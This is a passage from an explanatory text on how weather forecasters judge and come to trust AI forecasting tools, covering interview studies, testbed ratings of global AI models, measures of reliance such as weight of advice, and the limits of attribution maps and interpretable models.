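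Some forecasters saw materials that described the tool as AI. The others saw the same materials with the words "new guidance" instead, and learned only at the end that the tool was AI.

### What forecasters want to know

In the survey before the interview, at least half of the forecasters called seven features essential both for learning about a tool and for using it. Four concerned performance: comparing the guidance with observations, and knowing how it tends to fail, how well its past forecasts matched events, and how that record compares with other guidance. The other three were being able to interact with the tool, seeing which inputs contributed to a particular output, and knowing what the input variables are.

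Other needs depended on the situation. When learning about a tool, forecasters wanted to look at its forecasts for past cases and to know why it works or fails. On shift, they wanted to compare it with similar guidance for the same hour and to see how its forecast for an event had changed from one run to the next. The Kansas forecaster might use a quiet afternoon in March to find out which storms the hail tool was trained on, but on a stormy day in May she would want to know whether its probability for her county has risen since the morning.

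Forecasters disagreed about how much they need to know about a model's inner workings. One said they would immediately adopt a model that did well, without knowing what was in it. Another did not trust black boxes and would believe in a model only after understanding it and seeing it in action, but added that the details matter less once trust is established. Several described building up a mental library of which model does best in which kind of weather. One had a favourite model because its weaknesses were familiar and easy to adjust for. Lee and See call this kind of trust specific.

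Some forecasters who have no time to try a tool during a storm look at its output afterwards and ask whether it would have helped. This is sensible, but it can bring back the forecaster's dilemma. If an office reviews only memorable storms, a tool that predicts large hail far too often will look excellent.

### First impressions

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail tool declined to rate it because they did not know enough about it. Most of those who gave low ratings also complained that they knew too little. One who gave a 2 had seen no comparison with observations or other models.

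Forecasters who gave middling or high ratings often said the output matched their conceptual model, their mental picture of how storms develop. One gave the storm classifier an 8 because its storm types fitted what they would expect from that weather system. Agreement with an expert is some evidence that a tool works, but a tool that always agreed with the forecaster would add nothing, and it is most valuable when it correctly disagrees.

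Forecasters can respond to surprising guidance by checking its inputs. When a classifier put a supercell behind a line of storms, where one forecaster would not generally expect one, the forecaster wanted to look at inputs such as the rotation of the simulated updraught to find out why. Such a check can expose a fault in the tool or show the forecaster something they had missed.

Forecasters also welcomed the storm classifier because they had no other guidance on storm type, which is hard to forecast and strongly affects which hazards to expect. The hail tool, by contrast, looked much like an existing product from the Storm Prediction Center, the national office for severe storm forecasts, as its developers had intended. Some forecasters gave usefulness as a reason for a high trustworthiness rating, but a tool can meet a need and still perform poorly. A forecaster with no other guidance on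 storm type may need to be more careful, because she has less to check the classifier against.

### Which information raised trust

Most of the information made forecasters think better of the tools:

| Information | Who saw it | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technique | All 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | All 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | All 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
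| Developers | All 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display | 9 (storm type) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model | 9 (storm type) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables | 7 (hail) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center | 7 (hail) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The published counts for training cover only 14 forecasters. Of the 94 judgements in the table, 71 were increases and only 3 were decreases.

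Verification information was the most persuasive of the four kinds that every forecaster saw. Forecasters singled out the reliability diagram, the hit rate and the false-alarm figures. The two who were not persuaded felt they had too little information to interpret the statistics. Another forecaster correctly read that the hail tool did well with low-probability events, but suspected a misreading because guidance usually struggles with them. A good result can evidently fail to persuade an expert because it is surprising, and a sentence of explanation beside the diagram might have resolved the doubt.

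Forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that people had labelled the storm images used to train the classifier. Some found this reassuring, while another pointed out that experts often disagree about a storm's type. Both reactions are reasonable, since a network trained on expert labels learns the experts' inconsistencies along with their knowledge.

Eleven forecasters had a higher opinion of a tool after reading about its developers, partly because the team included people with experience in operational forecasting. The other five did not care who the developers were. Some assumed that developers are experts, and others said they do not keep track of who makes their guidance.

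Forecasters disagreed most about the note explaining that the classifier was trained on storms from one weather model, the WRF, but used with another, the HRRR. Two forecasters trusted the classifier less for this reason, while four trusted it more, partly because the results made sense given their experience with the HRRR. This note also pointed most directly to a possible weakness. Most of the others described reasonable methods or good results, which partly explains why trust increased so often.

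### From first look to daily use

The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9 out of 10, and most were 7 or higher. A forecaster could give a high rating and still not be ready to use the tool. One whose final rating was 8 had seen only about two cases and wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Another, whose final rating was 6, wanted to see more events, including one with real radar data.

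Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters come to trust new guidance in three phases. In the first, a forecaster sees what the developers chose to present and checks whether it makes meteorological sense. In the second, she investigates the tool away from the forecast desk, examining its record, failures and past forecasts and trying to learn which inputs matter. In the third, she watches how it performs in real weather, compares it with observations and other guidance, and perhaps begins to use it. For the Kansas forecaster, the first phase might be an hour-long presentation in February, the second a few free afternoons in March, and the third the whole hail season.

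The phases can overlap or occur in a different order. The interviews provide direct evidence of only the first phase. Evidence for the other two comes from the survey and from forecasters' accounts of their habits with earlier tools, though studies of other forecasting products have found a similar process. If this account is right, frequent upgrades are an obstacle, because each new version may send forecasters back to the second phase before they have finished the third.

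### How much the ratings show

Cains and colleagues heard few new ideas in their last interviews, so 16 were enough to find out what kinds of reasons forecasters have, but they were too few to show how common each reason is. Verification raised trustworthiness for 14 of the 16 forecasters (88 per cent). If these were a random sample of all forecasters, the true share could lie between about 62 and 98 per cent. The sample was also limited to people who agreed to spend an hour and a half discussing new guidance.

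The rating scale has a single item, so an 8 could mean that the forecaster expects the tool to be accurate, finds it useful, or likes the people who made it. Separate items could distinguish these and would show whether verification changes beliefs about accuracy in particular. With one item, the change between a person's first and second ratings is more informative than a comparison between people, who may use the scale differently. This change can't be calculated for the three forecasters who gave no first rating.

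The researchers chose what the forecasters read, and they seem to have chosen well, since forecasters had asked for much of this information before they knew they would get it. But most forecasters had also said it was essential to know the ways a tool fails, and none of the six notes was devoted to that. A note showing the hail tool's worst misses might have produced many more decreases.

There was also no comparison group. Ratings might have risen somewhat after an hour of friendly conversation about the tool, whatever the notes contained. To rule this out, researchers could ask some forecasters to rate a tool twice with only irrelevant information in between.

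The most important gap is that nobody knows what rating the tools deserved, so a rise from 5 to 8 could be an improvement or a mistake. Showing half of the forecasters a weakened version of the tool, with honest verification, would test whether their trust was warranted, as Jacovi and colleagues define it. Cains and colleagues recommend comparing what forecasters say with what they do in training and on shift, which requires measuring reliance.

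### Does it matter that a tool is called AI?

Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference between forecasters who saw the AI label and those who did not. This is weak evidence that the label has no effect, because the groups had only ten and six members. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 2.2 points. The study could easily have missed a one-point drop in ratings caused by the label.

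*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined the 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, which ran until July 2023, so its results do not come from an independent sample. Fog is costly for shipping and aviation, and forecasters have few tools for it. The fog interviews also included a case study and analyses meant to explain the AI model's behaviour (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024, *NWS Forecaster Perceptions of New AI Guidance for Coastal Fog Prediction*).

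Across both sets of interviews, 12 forecasters saw no AI label. When the interviewers told them at the end that the tool was AI, none said that this made them think less of it. Several cared only whether it performed well. One said that it would now be extra important to know what data the model had learned from. Others were more enthusiastic, including one who would probably assume that a tool with machine learning was better than one without, but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think. Like a prejudice against AI, such optimism is not based on the tool's record, and it could lead a forecaster to rely on a poor tool.

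One forecaster with slightly negative views of AI learned that the fog tool was AI. Their opinion of the tool did not change, but their opinion of AI improved. Another forecaster suggested that training courses begin by revealing that a model forecasters have used for years contains machine learning. This would probably reassure sceptics, and the course would start with a tool whose record they already know.

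The version without the label still contained terms such as "convolutional neural network", which several forecasters recognized as AI. None did so in the earliest interviews, but many did in the later ones. Forecasters might also have been too polite to tell the interviewers that they disliked AI. The wording itself had some effect. Only one of the 29 forecasters preferred the term "artificial intelligence" to "machine learning". Some associated "artificial intelligence" with films and news stories about robots taking over, and "machine learning" with conferences and scientific papers.

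A larger survey supports the view that forecasters judge AI much as they judge other guidance. In *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) surveyed participants in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment of NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, an annual event where forecasters and researchers try out new tools together. The respondents, who numbered 133 according to McGovern, rated how important various factors were in judging a new product and said whether their answers would change if the product used machine learning.

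Researchers had often noticed that forecasters seemed slow to adopt machine learning, and a common explanation was that it is hard to see how the models reach their results. The survey found few differences in how participants evaluated machine learning and other guidance. If forecasters are slow to adopt machine learning, then, it may be largely because they are careful with any new product. But people who attend an experiment on new tools are probably more open to them than most, so the survey may understate resistance elsewhere.

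The differences between professions were larger. Operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreed notably about which factors determine whether a new product succeeds. A developer who asks colleagues instead of forecasters what forecasters need could therefore get the wrong answer. Interviews with more than 25 forecasters suggest one reason. In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked them what these three terms meant. In the preliminary results, forecasters talked about their own experience with a product, its display, and whether they could use it in discussions with colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters, whereas the research literature on AI concentrates on performance and technical methods.

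### What forecasters hope for and fear

None of the 29 forecasters opposed the use of AI in forecasting, but Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. Some forecasters said they knew almost nothing about AI, while two of the younger ones had studied machine learning in graduate school. Forecasters interviewed later had more practical experience with AI tools and attached more conditions to their support.

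Forecasters hoped for guidance that runs faster and more often, finds patterns in more data than a person can examine, and corrects known errors in other models. Some had expectations that current tools do not meet. Several thought that AI models keep learning from their mistakes, but most do not change after training unless someone retrains them. A forecaster who believed that the hail tool had learned from last week's miss would start trusting it again too soon. One forecaster praised AI guidance for being free of human bias, although people had labelled the storm classifier's training images.

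Forecasters' main technical worry was rare events. One was "really skeptical" of replacing physics-based models altogether, and would not trust a machine learning model on extremes if its data held only one example for the county. The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet, published later, only partly supports this worry, because it suggests that examples from elsewhere can help. Counting only examples from the county is therefore too strict.

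Many forecasters also said that they or their colleagues feared AI would replace them. The forecasters said they would still accept any tool that helped the service protect life and property. Some expected to spend less time on guidance and more on advising partners such as the Coast Guard. These statements may well be sincere, but a public servant would be expected to say the same things to an interviewer.

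### Forecasters and global AI models

Participants in the 2024 Spring Forecasting Experiment judged AI models that forecast the whole atmosphere, unlike the prototypes in the interviews, which each did one narrow job. In *Advancing Hazardous Weather Prediction in the 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed*, Clark, Jirak and colleagues (2024) call this the testbed's first evaluation of its kind. Participants compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet version 2 with the GFS, looking mainly at winds and pressure patterns about 5.5 km up, which help determine where severe storms can form.

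The GFS came first on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on 4, but their average ratings were closer. According to McGovern, the difference between those averages was not significant, while the other two AI models rated significantly lower. Forecasters and other participants agreed on the best model and on the best AI model. No AI model stood out consistently from day to day, so a forecaster could not have relied on one and ignored the others.

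Participants preferred the GFS more strongly than objective scores supported. One reason, Clark and colleagues report, was that the AI forecasts were too smooth and often missed shortwave troughs, small dips in the upper-level flow that influenced the day's severe weather. Training on squared error causes this smoothing, so the objection was more than a matter of taste. But the evaluation also favored the GFS, because it treated the GFS analysis as the truth, and that analysis starts from a short GFS forecast.

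Knowing the developers mattered least among the factors that participants said affected their trust in global AI models. But in the interviews by Cains and colleagues, information about developers had raised trustworthiness for 11 of 16 interviewees. Both results could be right, because someone who learns that a team is experienced may think a little better of its tool but still rank this last among other considerations.

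The testbed repeated the exercise in 2025 with model names hidden, and AI did much better. *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* (Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of week-ahead forecasts from five AI models. Some runs started from the GFS analysis and others from ECMWF's.

| Starting analysis | Highest-rated AI model | AI models compared with the centre's physics-based model |
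|---|---|---|
| GFS | Pangu-Weather | All rated higher than the GFS except Aurora |
| ECMWF | AIFS | Most rated very similar to ECMWF's model |

Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, was much smoother than the others and often had very weak winds. Participants evidently still disliked blurred forecasts, but they no longer found the blurring in the other models serious enough to prefer the GFS.

Pangu-Weather rose from significantly below the GFS to the top of its group in a year. Hiding the model names may have contributed, but the participants and the weather had also changed. To isolate the effect of the names, the testbed would have to show them to half the participants and hide them from the rest on the same days.

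Models that started from ECMWF's analysis also received higher ratings overall than those that started from the GFS analysis. In a direct comparison, participants found that GraphCast predicted the position and strength of large weather systems more accurately when it started from ECMWF's analysis. With the GFS analysis, it tended to make the jet streams too weak. So a forecaster who says she trusts GraphCast should specify which analysis it starts from.

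In both years, participants compared forecasts with an analysis of what had happened. Their ratings therefore measure how good the forecasts looked to experts afterwards. They do not show how well these experts would have decided how far to rely on a model before the outcome was known, as a forecaster on shift must. The forecasts were also for a week ahead, far earlier than any warning would be issued.

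### Objections to physically inconsistent output

Some users object to AI output even when it scores well. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States in 2025 and 2026, most of whom worked with AI weather models or their output. One, who runs a private weather company, described a workshop where operational forecasters met a researcher who worked on GraphCast. The forecasters said they could not use the model because it had "no physical consistency". The researcher offered to optimize for whatever metrics they named.

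The story is second-hand, and only four of the 18 worked or had worked for NOAA, so it cannot show how common the objection is. But it does show two ideas of what makes a model trustworthy. The researcher treated the complaint as a missing score, while the forecasters wanted output in which the variables fit together in every situation, including those nobody had thought to write a score for. The same company head gave a forecast of 80 degrees Fahrenheit (27°C) with two feet of snow as an example of output that users of AI models must learn to tolerate.

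Consistency also matters to users who feed weather forecasts into models of air quality, rivers and the ocean. These models often assume that the variables obey physical laws. If a forecast has heavy snow on warm ground, a river model might have no sensible way to calculate the melt. A forecaster can notice such an error and discount it, but an automated river model would use the numbers anyway. A service that replaced its weather model could therefore have to rebuild or retrain several other models.

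Several current AI weather models do well on tests of hydrostatic and geostrophic balance, so Martin and Lin's stronger claim, that these models break fundamental physical laws, is too sweeping. The GraphCast researcher offered roughly this kind of test. The forecasters still had a point, because the tests cover only some of the relationships that an experienced forecaster checks by eye.

AI models are fast enough to produce ensembles of thousands of forecasts, but one interviewee also questioned what range of possible weather those forecasts represent. Calibration results for FGN and other recent ensembles address this doubt fairly well for ordinary weather. The doubt is still reasonable for record-breaking events, where there is less evidence.

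### Building tools with forecasters

Developers would find many of these problems earlier if forecasters took part in development. Cains and colleagues recommend that developers treat forecasters as partners from the start and visit forecast offices to watch them work. Harrison (2022) took this approach in *Machine Learning Co-Production in Operational Meteorology*, developing two tools with forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center. One predicts lightning hazards, and the other imitates the center's severe thunderstorm and tornado watches, which alert counties that such storms are possible. This second tool adjusts the watch area as the expected time and place of the storms change.

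McGovern describes a development cycle based on this approach. Developers first learn how forecasters work, for instance by shadowing a shift. The forecasters then list requirements, which the tool must meet to be useful, and "desirements", which are other features they would like. The team agrees on a design, builds a prototype and evaluates it. For a hail tool, a requirement might be that the output arrives before the morning briefing, and a desirement might be that clicking on a county shows the inputs. If the team finds during evaluation that the output arrives an hour late, it returns to the design.

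Official procedures for moving research into operations lay out development as a straight line, so returning to an earlier stage can look like failure. The new cycle instead measures progress by the goals a project has met. This should make it easier for a team to admit that a tool needs changing rather than release it with a known fault.

Working with forecasters from the beginning is not always best. McGovern notes that research challenging current practice may need a working prototype first. If developers had asked forecasters some years ago whether they wanted a global model that solves no equations, the forecasters might well have said no. Security rules and limited access to data can also make early collaboration difficult. Two finished tools also don't prove that collaboration makes tools better. A fair test would have one team build a tool with forecasters and another build the same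 tool without them.

Forecasters' input can also raise trust directly. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues that guidance would seem more trustworthy if people knew that colleagues from other local offices had given input. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, that trust is warranted only if the input improved the tool. Developers could help show whether it did by publishing what they changed in response to forecasters' comments, along with the tool's scores before and after each change.

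## Measuring reliance, and whether explanations improve it

A forecaster who rates a hail-forecasting tool 8 out of 10 may still publish her own forecast whenever the tool disagrees with her. The rating reflects her opinion of the tool, so to measure how much she relies on it, researchers have to compare what she forecasts with the tool to what she would have forecast without it.

### Why stated trust and behaviour come apart

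People give one general opinion when they rate their trust in an aid, but they choose whether to rely on it in each case. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe studies with conflicting findings on how closely trust and reliance are related. One found a strong relationship. In another, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. In a third, people were given a conversational bot to help with comprehension questions, and what they reported differed so much from what they did that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

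*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

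Even when trust affects behaviour, it can both help and harm. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 crowd workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its advice when it was right, but also slightly more likely to abandon their own correct answers when it was wrong. A weather service that only raised its forecasters' trust in AI guidance could expect them to follow it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

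### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It can be high without any reliance, because a good forecaster and a good tool often reach the same answer separately. The *switching rate* excludes those cases because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

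Both suit yes-or-no decisions. For a number, such as a probability or a temperature, psychologists use the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{B - A}{R - A}$$

Here $A$ is the person's first estimate, $R$ is the recommendation and $B$ is the person's final estimate. If the Kansas forecaster starts at 15 per cent and the tool recommends 30, the weight is 1 if she publishes 30, 0 if she stays at 15, and 6/15, or 0.4, if she publishes 21. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the recommendation. A forecaster who goes from 29 to 31 per cent after seeing a recommendation of 30 has a weight of 2, although the estimate has barely changed.

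Love and colleagues give 0.3 as the typical average, so people usually favour their own first estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people adjusted only modestly for the adviser's apparent quality, moving 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality.

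Whether 0.3 is too low depends on who is more accurate. Suppose neither the forecaster nor the tool is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is then

$$w = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_R$ are the typical sizes of her errors and the tool's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are typically twice as large as the tool's, it is 0.8. In practice their errors are related, because both start from the same physics-based models, so the formula is only a rough guide.

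An average weight can also hide how people use advice. Someone who ignores the advice in 70 per cent of cases and adopts it completely in the rest has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found such a mixture, with clusters at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues asked 89 students and online participants to judge the proportions of orange and blue in an image after giving them a machine's recommendation. They collected enough judgements from each person to analyse each one separately. Plain averaging described most people best, though some gave more weight to recommendations far from their own estimate and others gave less.

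### Accepting good advice and resisting bad advice

To measure whether people rely on the right advice, Schemmer and colleagues record a person's decision before and after showing the AI's advice, and count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person accepts the advice when they started out wrong and the advice is correct. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their initial answer when it is correct and the advice is wrong.

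Suppose a person and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases:

| First answers | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

The person accepts correct advice in 21 of 30 cases (70 per cent) and resists wrong advice in 4 of 10 (40 per cent). The agreement rate is 87 per cent and the switching rate is 27 out of 40, or about 68 per cent, but neither rate shows how poorly the person distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice.

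The pair is right in 75 cases. The person alone would have been right in 60 and the AI alone in 80. So the AI makes the person much better, but the person makes the AI worse. To beat the AI, the person has to rescue more cases than they spoil. Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as

$$\text{resistance rate} \times 10 > (1 - \text{acceptance rate}) \times 30$$

where 10 and 30 are the numbers of cases in which only the person or only the AI was right at first. The left side is 4 and the right side is 9, which accounts for the five cases by which the pair falls short of the AI. With the same resistance, the person would have to accept at least 27 of the 30 correct pieces of advice to come out ahead. With the same acceptance, they would have to hold firm in all 10 of the other cases.

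The person in this example is also not very good at telling right advice from wrong, since they switched in 70 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 60 per cent when it was wrong. Someone who switched just as often but at random would have been right in 73.5 cases on average, so the person's judgement about when to switch added only 1.5 correct cases.

Schemmer and colleagues note that people who cannot tell when an AI is wrong do best on average by always following the more accurate of the AI and their own judgment. Here that would mean always following the AI, which gives 80 correct answers and a resistance rate of zero. An office might still object, because a count of correct answers treats every error alike. If the AI's errors included the worst hailstorm of the year, correcting that one error could be worth more than the several correct answers lost by wrongly overriding the AI.

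Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define it differently. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person was wrong to begin with. By that definition, the person in the example over-relied in 16 of 20 cases, or 80 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person was right at first and so could be misled, which gives 6 of 10, or 60 per cent.

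Both rates are harder to use in weather forecasting. Suppose the right policy is to warn when the chance of hail is above 25 per cent, and the tool gives a well-calibrated probability of 30 per cent. A forecaster who had estimated 15 per cent and decided not to warn now issues a warning. Seven times in ten no hail will fall, and her decision will be counted as accepting wrong advice, although she was right to accept it. Comparing the Brier scores of her probabilities before and after she sees the tool's forecast avoids this problem. If hail follows on 30 per cent of such days, moving from 15 to 30 per cent improves her expected score from 0.2325 to 0.21.

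The two-step procedure also changes the behaviour it measures. People who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this could explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. Forecasters on shift, however, usually look at guidance before settling on an answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded an initial decision, and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers.

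### Do human forecasters improve on guidance?

Evidence from professionals comes from long records rather than experiments. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared forecasters at this US national centre with the guidance available to them. For two decades, the forecasters' critical success index for predicting an inch (25.4 mm) of rain in a day, one day ahead, was 20 to 40 per cent higher than those of the two main American models. From 2008 to 2012, it was 5 to 15 per cent higher than that of ECMWF's model.

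Those comparisons were with single, uncorrected model forecasts. A computer program can correct for a model's known dry bias, just as forecasters can. The centre's automatic product, which combined several models and adjusted the result for their usual errors, was ready about an hour before the human forecast. In 2012 the two did about equally well, even for falls of three inches. For daily high temperatures five to seven days ahead, the corrected average of ECMWF's ensemble beat the forecasters. Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, likewise recall that averages of statistically corrected guidance had performed particularly well against people in forecasting contests.

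When forecasters changed a statistical temperature forecast by at least 4.4°C, which they seldom did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 per cent on average. Their small, frequent changes reduced it by about 5 per cent. This is the closest we have to a resistance rate for working forecasters, and it suggests that they can recognize some large errors. But they could also see other models, so they may have made some of these changes because they relied on different guidance. The statistical forecast was also not the best available, and the records end in 2012, long before global AI models.

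Forecasters now have less room to make such corrections. According to a NOAA webinar for users (2026), an automated blend of models now serves as the National Weather Service's gridded forecast for four to seven days ahead in the contiguous United States, with only minor edits by the Weather Prediction Center. Novak and colleagues report the meteorologist Lance Bosart's warning that forecasters may lose their skill at spotting when to depart from guidance as more of the work is automated. If so, a 2012 record of successful departures may overstate the skill of current forecasters, who have less practice.

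In the more recent NOAA experiment by Flora and colleagues, machine-learning guidance improved participants' outlooks, but comparing group averages cannot show whether participants noticed when the guidance was wrong.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can rely on AI too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system when they should have followed other evidence or their own judgement. In the 100-case example, it would explain the six correct answers that the person gave up. Raees and Papangelis attribute such over-reliance to complacency and a belief that the system is superior. They report that people rely on AI more when they lack expertise and the task is hard, and less when an error would have consequences for them. For instance, people check more carefully before sending an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

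These findings come mostly from laypeople, and it is hard to say how they apply to a forecast office. Forecasters' expertise and high stakes should protect them from overreliance, but hard problems and little time may make it more likely. Every measure described so far would also miss one form of automation bias. If a tool shows nothing over a county and the forecaster therefore never looks there, she forms no first opinion that the tool could change.

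*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency. Love and colleagues summarize an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people made forecasts and could then use either their own or an algorithm's. After seeing the algorithm err, they lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake. In another experiment, people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from a machine. They preferred their own answers even though the machine was more accurate.

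Any useful tool will soon provoke this reaction. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time has only an 11 per cent chance of getting all of its first ten cases right. If the person in the 100-case example stopped using it after its first error, they would get 60 answers right instead of 75. The problem is worse for hail forecasts, because a 10 per cent forecast followed by hail looks like a mistake even when the tool is perfectly calibrated.

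However, Raees and Papangelis cite work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. The same person can also show both this preference and aversion, following a tool without checking it until it visibly fails and then abandoning it. Neither Dietvorst's experiment nor the one with the soldiers tested weather forecasters, who see every model fail and keep using them. Forecasters may be less prone to aversion because they learn each model's particular weaknesses, but this is a guess.

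### What an attribution map shows

If people rely on AI in the wrong cases, an obvious remedy is to show them why it gave its answer. Many forecasters say they want to understand their models. A common way to explain a neural network is an *attribution map*, which scores each input by its share in the output and shows the scores as colours over the original map. A forecaster might see that a high chance of hail came mostly from the simulated winds to the south-west of her county.

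There are many ways to compute the numbers, and they answer different questions. Take an invented hail score

$$F = 3a + 2b$$

in which $a$ measures how much stronger than usual the updraught is and $b$ how much moister than usual the air is. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ today, so that the score is 11. A *gradient* map shows how much the score would change if each input rose by one unit. It gives 3 for the updraught and 2 for moisture. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 8 instead, which add up to today's score. The updraught has the stronger effect per unit, but moisture contributed more today. A forecaster who took the gradient map as the reason for today's score would look at the wrong input.

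In a real network, the gradient can miss an input's contribution. Suppose a score equals the input $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input, even though the input is the only reason for the score. *Integrated gradients* instead averages the gradient between a baseline and the present value, then multiplies by the difference between them. From a baseline of 0, the average is 1/3 and the difference is 3, which gives the correct contribution of 1. From a baseline of 2, the contribution is 0, which is also correct because the score was already 1 there. The map therefore depends on the baseline, which its reader may not have chosen.

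Nobody can check the accuracy of such a map for an ordinary weather network, because the true contributions are unknown. Antonios Mamalakis, Imme Ebert-Uphoff and Elizabeth Barnes avoided this problem in 2022 by using artificial data. They generated maps resembling sea surface temperatures and computed an output from each with a formula that added up a known contribution from every point. They then trained a network to reproduce the output and compared the maps produced by several attribution methods with the known contributions.

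Some methods came close to the truth, but gradient maps did poorly, for the reason the invented hail score illustrates. The same group found other faults when it tested explanation methods on convolutional networks, the type used to classify storms. Some methods did not distinguish inputs that raised the output from inputs that lowered it, so a forecaster could easily mistake one for the other. Others assigned no importance to an input whose value was zero, even when that zero mattered.

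These tests are a good reason to try several methods and to distrust a map that only one of them produces. But a method that succeeded on artificial data may not be faithful to a global weather model, which is far more complicated. Even a perfectly faithful map shows only what the network used. If the network has learned to predict hail wherever there are towns, a faithful map will highlight the towns, but someone still has to notice that this makes no sense.

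### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite on the limits of AI explanations, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler account of what the model does. Rudin reasons that if the explanation agreed with the model in every case, it could replace the model. Since it doesn't, it must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

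An interpretable model avoids this because its users can follow the actual calculation. A hail model might add two points for a strongly rotating updraught, two for very unstable air and one for a low freezing level, then convert the total into a probability. A forecaster could see immediately if the rotation had been entered wrongly. Rudin also disputes the usual assumption that such models must be less accurate. She holds that careful work usually produces an interpretable model that performs about as well when the inputs are well-defined, meaningful quantities.

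The argument is persuasive for a tool like the hail forecaster's random forest, whose inputs are named properties of simulated storms. A person can read one of its trees but can't keep all 200 in mind, and it would be worth testing how much less skillful a short list of points would be. The argument is harder to apply to AIFS or GraphCast, which turn whole maps of the atmosphere into other maps. No one has a short list of rules that forecasts global weather. Forecasters can't follow every calculation in a physics-based model either, but they have learned to rely on those models because of their track record.

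*Concept bottleneck models* are a compromise between black-box and fully interpretable models. One part of the network detects which of a few named concepts are present in the raw input. A second part predicts the answer from a weighted sum of those concepts alone. Users can inspect the concepts, correct one and see how the prediction changes. In a hail tool, the concepts might include rotation and a low freezing level. If the model detected rotation but the radar showed none, the forecaster could switch that concept off and watch the probability fall. The first part of the network remains a black box, so she can see that it detected rotation but not why.

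### Do explanations reduce wrong reliance?

An explanation is meant to help people accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. Experiments have found the first effect more often than the second. In the hotel review experiment, half of the participants saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. They accepted correct advice in 38.9 per cent of cases, compared with 29.6 per cent without the highlighting, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They resisted wrong advice in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 71.9 per cent without the highlighting.

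Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people compliant, since mere compliance would also have lowered resistance significantly. That reading is generous, because in an experiment of this size the small observed fall in resistance is compatible with a true fall of about 10 points, as large as the gain in acceptance. People were also not significantly more accurate with the AI than on their own, with or without the highlighting. The task was a poor test of judgement, because people can barely tell fake reviews from real ones.

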